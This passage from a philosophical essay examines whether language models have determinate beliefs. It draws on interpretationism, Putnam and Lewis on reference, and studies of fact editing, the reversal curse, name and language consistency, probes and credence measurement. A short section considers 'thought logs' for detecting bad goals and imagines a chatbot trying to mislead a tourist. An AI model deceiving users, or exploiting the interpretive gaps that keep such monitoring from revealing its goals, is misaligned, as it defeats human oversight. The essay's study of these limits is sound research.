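Suppose the model outputs "London is on the Thames". This is true on the ordinary interpretation. On the exchanged interpretation, "London" stands for Paris, but "is on the Thames" is now true of Paris, so the sentence is still true. "London is north of Paris" is also true on both interpretations, and "Paris is on the Thames" is false on both.

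The same method works for any number of things and any number of names. Let π be an exchange that pairs each thing with exactly one thing. Ref₁(n) is what the name n stands for on the ordinary interpretation, and Ext₁(F) is the set of things that the predicate F is true of. The exchanged interpretation is:

Ref₂(n) = π(Ref₁(n))

Ext₂(F) = { π(x) : x ∈ Ext₁(F) }

It follows that:

Ref₂(n) ∈ Ext₂(F) ⇔ Ref₁(n) ∈ Ext₁(F)

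So "n is F" is true on one interpretation exactly when it is true on the other. If we treat relations in the same way, this holds for every sentence the model could build from these expressions. Asking the model more questions won't help us choose between the interpretations, because the exchanged one fits every answer as well as the ordinary one does.

How much this matters for belief depends on what propositions are. If "is on the Thames" means "is paired with a city on the Thames" on the exchanged interpretation, then "London is on the Thames" is still true in exactly the possible worlds where London is on the Thames, because Paris is paired with London. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, as in Stern's semantics, the model believes the same proposition on both interpretations, and only what the parts of the sentence contribute differs. But for Salmón, or for Crimmins and Perry,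 London itself is part of the proposition, so the two interpretations ascribe different beliefs.

Other rival interpretations differ in the proposition believed on any theory, with the system's desires adjusted to match. Suppose a chatbot recommends London to a tourist. We can explain the recommendation by saying that the chatbot believes London is pretty and wants him to enjoy himself, or that it believes London is ugly and wants him to be disappointed.

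*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, argues from the indeterminacy of interpretation against thought logging. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint equally well, there may be no single series of thoughts to record, and the log's contents will depend on choices its builders made beforehand. The paper concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or defend constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

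A supporter of thought logging could borrow an idea from supervaluation and record only what every acceptable interpretation agrees on. This would work well enough for the exchange of London and Paris, since both interpretations agree about when the belief is true, but it would work badly for the tourist, because the log would leave out whether the chatbot was trying to mislead him.

### What could exclude the rivals

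Stricter standards of rationality don't help with the exchange, because it preserves every logical relation between the model's sentences. If the model's beliefs are consistent on one interpretation, they are consistent on the other. Such standards could help with the tourist if they covered desires too. Lewis thought that a good interpretation should give Karl beliefs and desires that are reasonable for someone with his life history, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to disappoint a stranger. But thought logs are used partly to discover whether a system has acquired bad goals. If we assume from the start that its goals are reasonable, we will interpret the log as showing reasonable goals even if the system has bad ones.

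The system's inner structure is better evidence than its behaviour alone. There is probably an internal difference between a chatbot that recommends London because it finds the city pretty and one that is trying to mislead, and researchers might be able to detect it. An interpretationist who counts only behaviour can't use this evidence, but Lewis's version of interpretationism allows it. Inner structure doesn't rule out the exchange, though, because both interpretations concern the same states, connected in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone doesn't settle which of several similarly structured things a state refers to. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible*, likewise deny that a symbol's role in the computation determines its reference.

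In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis replies to Putnam that some things and properties are better candidates for reference than others because they are more natural. Being on the Thames is a fairly natural property for a city, while being paired with a city on the Thames is artificial. Lewis offered a similar solution for thoughts. *Einleitung* (2025), the introduction to a German collection of Putnam's essays, gives Putnam's objection to this kind of reply, which is that any theory of which interpretation we meant would itself have several interpretations, and so would any theory we added to explain it.

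Lewis has a good answer to this. If some properties really are more natural than others, that fact restricts reference whether or not anyone has a theory about it. He is not adding a sentence about naturalness to our theory, which would then need interpreting. A supporter of causal theories can similarly reply that the causal chain leading to the model's word "London" starts from London, not Paris, whatever the model's words "cause" and "chain" refer to. Either reply seems enough to rule out the exchange. Naturalness is less useful for deciding between closer rivals. In Friedman and Duede's example, a state might represent either truth or wide acceptance among experts, and neither property is obviously artificial.

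Chalmers also suggests that *narrow* content, which depends only on what is inside the system, would often be enough. In his example, people on another planet use the word "water" for a different liquid that looks and behaves the same. Their word refers to that liquid and ours to water, but both groups might think of their liquid as something like "the clear liquid around here". A log could similarly record that the model thinks of London as "the city that people call 'London'", even if we couldn't establish which city that is. This resembles the epistemic content in Chalmers's theory of human belief reports. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker describes Lewis's strategy as the most developed attempt he knows to begin from what is internal.

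We would learn from narrow content how the model thinks of a thing, but not which thing it is thinking about. Pierre's case was the opposite, since the report identified the city but not how he thought of it. But the description contains "city" and "people", and someone who takes Putnam's argument seriously can reassign what those words refer to as well. To prevent this, a supporter of narrow content has to show that a state's inner role is enough by itself to give it *some* content.

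### Several kinds of belief, and the need for behaviour

Even if we knew what a state was about, we might still wonder whether to call it a belief. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which is the real one are at least partly verbal. For many purposes we can use a more general notion that doesn't require a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it, in a sense that leaves open whether it believes or wants anything.

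This makes it easier to say that a model has beliefs of some kind, but it doesn't determine what they are about. Even a quasi-belief that London is pretty has to be about London and not Paris, so we still need a theory of content.

Which notion we choose also affects what evidence we need. Friedman and Duede distinguish believing something from merely accepting it, that is, treating it as a good enough basis for action. Suppose a tourist office asks a model to write a brochure in praise of London. The model may treat it as settled that London is pretty while writing the brochure, but not when asked for an honest comparison of European capitals. A probe of its activations during the brochure task alone might not distinguish acceptance from belief. Friedman and Duede say that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what one accepts varies with what is at stake.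 To tell them apart, we have to change the evidence and the stakes and see how the model behaves. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on internal mechanisms cannot replace the study of behaviour in many settings.

This seems right, and it counts against any thought log that relies on activations alone. It also makes the choice of believer matter again. Tests in many settings usually involve many conversations, so if each conversation has its own believer, no single believer has taken all the tests. The results are then evidence about the belief in the user's own conversation only if that conversation resembles the others. Lewis's postscript gives some support for using them this way, since it allows facts about others of Karl's kind to bear on what Karl believes. But we would still need to show that the conversations are alike in the relevant respect, and in the brochure case they may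 not be.

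## Experiments on whether a language model has one belief or several

Because Pierre has two notions of London, someone reporting his beliefs can mean one of them and not the other. Reports about a language model could also leave open which notion is meant, if the model has something that works as notions do. Researchers seldom put the question this way, but many have tested whether a model gives the same answer about a thing whichever name, language or direction the question uses.

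### The tower in two cities

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov looked for where a model stores a fact. They scrambled the activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer placed the tower in Paris. Then they restored the original activations one point at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. The results pointed to the middle layers, as the model processes the tower's name. After they changed some weights there, the model placed the tower in Rome and even wrote that it was across from St Peter's Basilica.

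A later post on the forum LessWrong, *But is it really in Rome*, tested how widely such edits applied, mostly in the early model GPT-2. The edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome worked only if the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When a prompt started from Rome, the model produced text about the Colosseum, and when it started from Paris, the model still placed the tower there. Another edit changed the source of cheese from cow's milk to cow's dung. The model gave the new answer for "cheese" but the old one for "fromage".

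The edits do not show that the model had one notion of cheese for each language, because they are better evidence of what the editing missed than of how the model stored the fact beforehand. The post compares editing to brain surgery. If a surgeon cut one connection in a man's brain, he might start giving conflicting answers even if he had only one notion before the operation. The same kind of edit also sometimes changed the answers about cheddar, feta and gouda, so it did not affect just one word, and the post warns that the results were finicky.

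### Facts learned in one direction

Training a model on new facts is a fairer test than editing its internals. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came first for some celebrities and the description for others. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that when these researchers gave a model the second half of a fact and asked for the first, the right answer was no more likely than random words.

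*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a common summary of this finding, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", can mislead, because "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, a model trained on "Rex is a dog" should not learn that a dog is Rex. A fair test needs a question that properly inverts the original statement, such as who directed the film.

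On Crimmins and Perry's picture, someone who learns about Daphne forms a notion of her and associates it with both her name and her film. We would expect him to recall either one when given the other. The model seems to have something more like a directory entry, which one can look up only by name. The comparison is not quite fair, though, since people also recall many things, such as the alphabet, more easily in one direction.

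The problem persists under standard training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, showed models many facts in both directions so that they could learn that the relations were reversible. They gave the remaining facts in one direction only. Models trained to predict the next word scored close to zero on the missing reversals in all four tests. Models trained by two other methods, which have them fill in hidden words, scored 86 and 45 per cent on the invented celebrities. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

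Coda-Forno and her or his co-authors also checked whether the successful models had a single representation that served both directions.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activations for a fact lay far from those for its reverse. A simple probe could not reliably tell whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to some other fact. They conclude that these models probably store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. Their probe could have missed a more complicated connection, and their largest model had only four billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading models.

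### Different names for one person

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions about each subject under different names. The questions covered 14,672 facts from the database Wikidata. The other names came from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. One model, Pythia-12B, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also named the wrong sport for José García Castro, but the right one when the question called him Pepillo II.

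In a preliminary test, Pythia-12B gave inconsistent answers to 23.7 per cent of the pairs of questions. Across the 13 models, small differences in spelling caused the least inconsistency, while aliases and abbreviations caused more. Larger models were often more consistent, but even GPT-4o-mini, the only proprietary model in the study, sometimes changed its answer when the name changed.

These models do not seem to keep a separate notion for every name, since some information seems to pass from one name to another. Accuracy under a name rose with how often that name appeared in the training text, but it also tended to rise with how often the person appeared under any name. The mistakes are limited evidence of double notions, because a wrong answer may only reflect ignorance of a name, as when someone who has never heard of Jack Back guesses "actor". To be in Pierre's position, a model would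 need settled information under both names and no link between them, and a count of right and wrong answers can't show this.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, using activations. The researchers gave five models sentences that mention people, places and teams, and measured whether the activations for mentions of one thing lay close together and apart from those for other things, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 when different things shared a name, like Georgia the country and Georgia the American state, and between 0.66 and 0.8 when one thing had several names. In Llama-2 7B, the score for varied names rose from 0.3 at the start to 0.81 by the eighth layer, so the model brings different names for a thing together as it processes the context. It did worse with very dissimilar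 names, such as "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" for one basketball team.

These clusters are the closest thing in the experiments to notions. They exist only while the model is processing a text, whereas a person's notions last. But the model's weights give it a lasting tendency to form such clusters, and Crimmins and Perry allowed that notions might be dispositions of the brain to enter certain patterns of activity.

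A notion also has to connect a thing with its properties. For a passage in which Greg is a nurse and Carol is a pilot, the model must represent who has which job. Chalmers cites a 2024 paper by Feng and colleagues as work on reading whole propositions from a model. Their probes identify the names and properties in a passage, then use another pattern in the activations to match each name with its property.

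The LessWrong post describes a different kind of connection for facts that a model has learned in training. When the model reads "The Eiffel Tower", its middle layers add many facts about the tower to the activations at once. Later in the sentence, the model selects the fact that fits the context. If this is right, it explains why the edit worked only when the tower's name was in the prompt, since nothing else would make the model retrieve the altered fact.

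### The same claim in eight languages

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to judge 1,500 claims true or false in English and seven other languages. They scored each model by how reliably it rated true claims above false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. The gap was widest in the two smallest models and almost disappeared in some large ones; in Qwen-32B it was 0.006.

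The most striking case is Llama-3B in Arabic. It scored 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on its activations for the Arabic claims scored 0.871, so the model had the information it needed but didn't use it in its answers.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues adjusted the activations for each language to line up with the English ones:

h → (h − μ_Arabic) R + μ_English

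Here h is the list of activations for a claim, the two μ terms are averages over many claims in each language, and R is a rotation, which changes directions but not distances. To see why this can help, suppose that in English, true claims have 2 as their first number and false ones have −2, and the model bases its answer on the first number. In Arabic, the difference appears in the second number instead, so the model's answers are no better than chance. A 90-degree rotation moves the difference to the first number, where the model can use it. Correcting the activations this way at three layers raised Llama-3B's Arabic score to 0.841. The correction is the same for every claim in a language, so it can't add information about which claims are true. When the researchers matched the claims to the wrong translations before calculating the rotation, the average score across models fell well below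 its uncorrected level.

So a model that seems to have two opinions can have one body of information, which it uses well in one language and badly in another. But Ahmad and colleagues attribute a little over half of the gap to weaker representations outside English, which no rotation can repair. They also used models well behind the best of 2026 and did not test French. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled 20 free-form answers to each question from four newer models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b, and found that their answers were also systematically unstable across languages.

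Some models, like Pierre, seem not to have connected two names for one thing. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models hardly ever recall a fact consistently across languages if they represent the things it is about differently in each. Prompts that helped a model match the names also made its answers more consistent, much as Pierre would change his mind if a friend told him that Londres is London.

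Agreement between languages is harder to interpret than disagreement. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes that a perfectly accurate model must be perfectly consistent, so it compares pairs of answers separately by whether both, one or neither is correct. Wrong answers are more revealing here, because a model might learn a truth separately from French and English text and give the same answer in both languages without having connected the two. If it makes the same unusual mistake in both languages, the answers are more likely to have a single source.

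Training can change how much a model's representations are shared between languages. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. One method improved accuracy most and another improved consistency most, but the second failed to carry over to free-form answers. A third method, which pooled rewards across languages, carried over best and seemed to make the model share more of its representations between languages. If a model has representations like these instead of notions, developers can merge them unintentionally, and a belief report that was indeterminate about an earlier model may be determinate about a later one.

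### When a representation counts as a belief

Even if a probe finds a state that differs between true and false claims, the model may not believe the claims that the state marks as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting a representation as belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

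- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: it respects logic, and it gives the same verdict on sentences that mean the same.
- Uniformity: one method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, in producing its output.

No single condition is enough. Some early probes were over 80 per cent accurate on simple facts, but their training sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes had found something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein also describe how to test whether a model uses a state. In their example, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards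 falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the state.

The state that the probe found in Llama-3B does well on the accuracy condition in Arabic but badly on the use condition, because the model's answers don't follow it. So it seems wrong to say without qualification that the model believes the Arabic claims this state marks as true.

If direct reference is true, "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was bald" mean the same, so Jones, who accepts one and rejects the other, fails the coherence condition. But nobody would conclude that he has no beliefs about Cicero. Herrmann and Levinstein can reply that coherence comes in degrees and that people aren't perfectly coherent either, but neither Jones nor Pierre is reasoning badly at all. It would be better to require coherence only among beliefs that involve the same way of thinking, because a test that also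 penalizes conflicts between different ways of thinking will count against models that resemble Pierre.

### Measuring how confident a model is

A model that answers "yes" in one language and "no" in another may simply be unsure. Researchers often credit models with credences, or degrees of confidence. They measure these by asking the model for a percentage, by asking it a question many times and counting the answers, or by looking up the probability it gives to the word "Yes". Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have credences, but doubt that any of these methods tracks them.

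The percentage that a model reports is partly a matter of chance, because the program selects its words at random from the likely ones. Counting many answers reduces this problem, but the result depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses:

p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σᵢ e^(x_i / T)

Here x_k is the score that the model gives to word k, T is the temperature and p_k is the word's probability. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only candidates and that "yes" scores one point higher. The model will answer "yes" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2, although nothing in the model has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, as in training, and sampling from all the words. They say that even then we lack a reason to think that how often the model gives an answer reflects a credence.

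If we measure a language model's belief by the probability that it answers "yes", we leave out "sure" and "absolutely", which mean the same. We can add up the probabilities of all such answers and compare the total with the total for "no", but "probably" is also an answer, and it is unclear how to combine 70 per cent for "yes" with 12 per cent for "probably". The probabilities also change when we reword the question. Translation is a drastic rewording, so the French and English versions may give different probabilities, and it is hard to see why either should have priority.

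### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder ask whether one hidden number, the degree of belief, can account for a model's answers to many different prompts, rather than treating any single answer as the belief. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each case had 16 prompts. In three of them, they asked the model how likely something was, as a number, a range or a rating. In the other 13, they asked it for decisions, including bets at stated odds and choices with stated penalties for each kind of mistake.

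For a yes-or-no decision j, their model is:

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z)

Here z is the degree of belief, a_j = 1 means that the language model takes the action, and logit(x) is log(x / (1 − x)). The numbers α_j and β_j are fixed for each prompt, and β_j must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated z for a new case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

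The predictions were accurate for the most capable models. They put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate for kinds of decision and areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the model. Weaker models were much less predictable and more affected by wording, and they often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was described as a bet.

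Of the prompts, a plain request for a numerical probability was a very good measure by itself. For the best models, it preserved over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This partly answers Keeling and Street, since the number a model reports is closely connected with what it decides. But they were asking about a mental state that causes behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder claim only that talk of belief is useful for prediction, which an interpretationist will think is enough.

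Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and the predictions did not detectably improve. This is the best evidence so far that a capable model can have one belief about a matter rather than several. But their prompts varied the task and kept the description of the case the same. They did not change the patient's name or translate the question. If someone asked Pierre sixteen questions about whether to spend a weekend in "London", all in English, a single degree of belief would explain his answers too.

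Answers varied more between conversations. For two models, Smolin and Wilder collected several lines of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning came before. Answers that followed one line of reasoning still helped predict those that followed another, but usually less well.

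### Assertion without belief

All of this relies on what models say, and one can say something without believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd, although both parts could be true at once. The usual explanation is that the speaker, by asserting that it is raining, presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the words aloud.

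Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, recognise this. The models judged remarks by a fictional speaker, Robin, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models rated these remarks less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Acceptance of the same remark then rose by 40 percentage points on average, or by 53 when the models reasoned first. Acceptance of ordinary remarks rose far less.

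The models did less well at connecting these judgements with Robin's state of mind. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. When asked what she would say, most models answered that she would say it is not safe, and ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe that." But when asked who might say that sentence, they accepted that someone in just her position could. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

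The study examines how models judge Robin and leaves open whether their own assertions express beliefs. But the difference between asserting and reading aloud matters for any belief report based on a model's answers, because Kripke's disquotation principle applies only to sincere assent. A model that is playing a character or continuing someone else's text may be more like Robin reading from her worksheet.

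### Yes in French, no in English

A model might answer "oui" when asked in French whether "la Tamise" flows through Oxford, but "no" when asked in English whether the Thames does. Does the model believe that the Thames flows through Oxford?

If the report means that the model believes this in some way or other, the French answer supports it. If the report is about what English-speaking users can expect to hear, it is false. If the researcher means neither, her report is like the one about Pierre when nothing determines which way of thinking is meant. With a model, though, she can run further tests, and they may show that the case is not like Pierre's at all.

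| What she finds | Likely explanation | A more definite report |
|---|---|---|
| In both languages, repeated answers split about evenly. | The model is unsure, and the two answers differed by chance. | It is about 50 per cent confident. |
| It answers "yes" in English if the question says "la Tamise". | It has not connected the two names. | It believes this of the river as "la Tamise" but not as "the Thames". |
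| A probe finds the claim marked as true in both languages, and realigning the activations changes the English answer to "yes". | It fails to use its information in English. | It represents the claim as true but denies it in English. |
| Its answers, decisions and internal states all differ by language, whichever name she uses. | It stores the matter separately for each language. | It believes this when working in French and disbelieves it when working in English. |
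| It answers "no" only while playing a character. | The denial was not sincere. | It denied this in a role, which is no evidence of what it believes. |

Only the case of the unconnected names closely resembles Pierre's. In the others, the report leaves open something else, such as how confident the model is or whether it was sincere, so asking which notion the researcher means would be a mistake.

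To make a report of a model's belief definite, a researcher should say which model she tested and whether she means the model in general or one conversation. She should give the language and wording of her questions, the name used in them, how many times she asked and at what temperature. She should also say whether she is relying on the model's answers, its decisions or a probe. For many purposes this much detail would be excessive. If the model gives the same answer across languages, names and tasks, a report that omits these details is true however they are filled in.

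She could also test directly whether the model has one belief or two. She would give the model Smolin and Wilder's sixteen kinds of prompt in both languages, about many rivers and towns, and check whether a single degree of belief for each claim predicts all the answers. If she needs one number for French and another for English, and each predicts the model's decisions in its own language, then "the model believes it" could mean either of two things, and she should say which she means.
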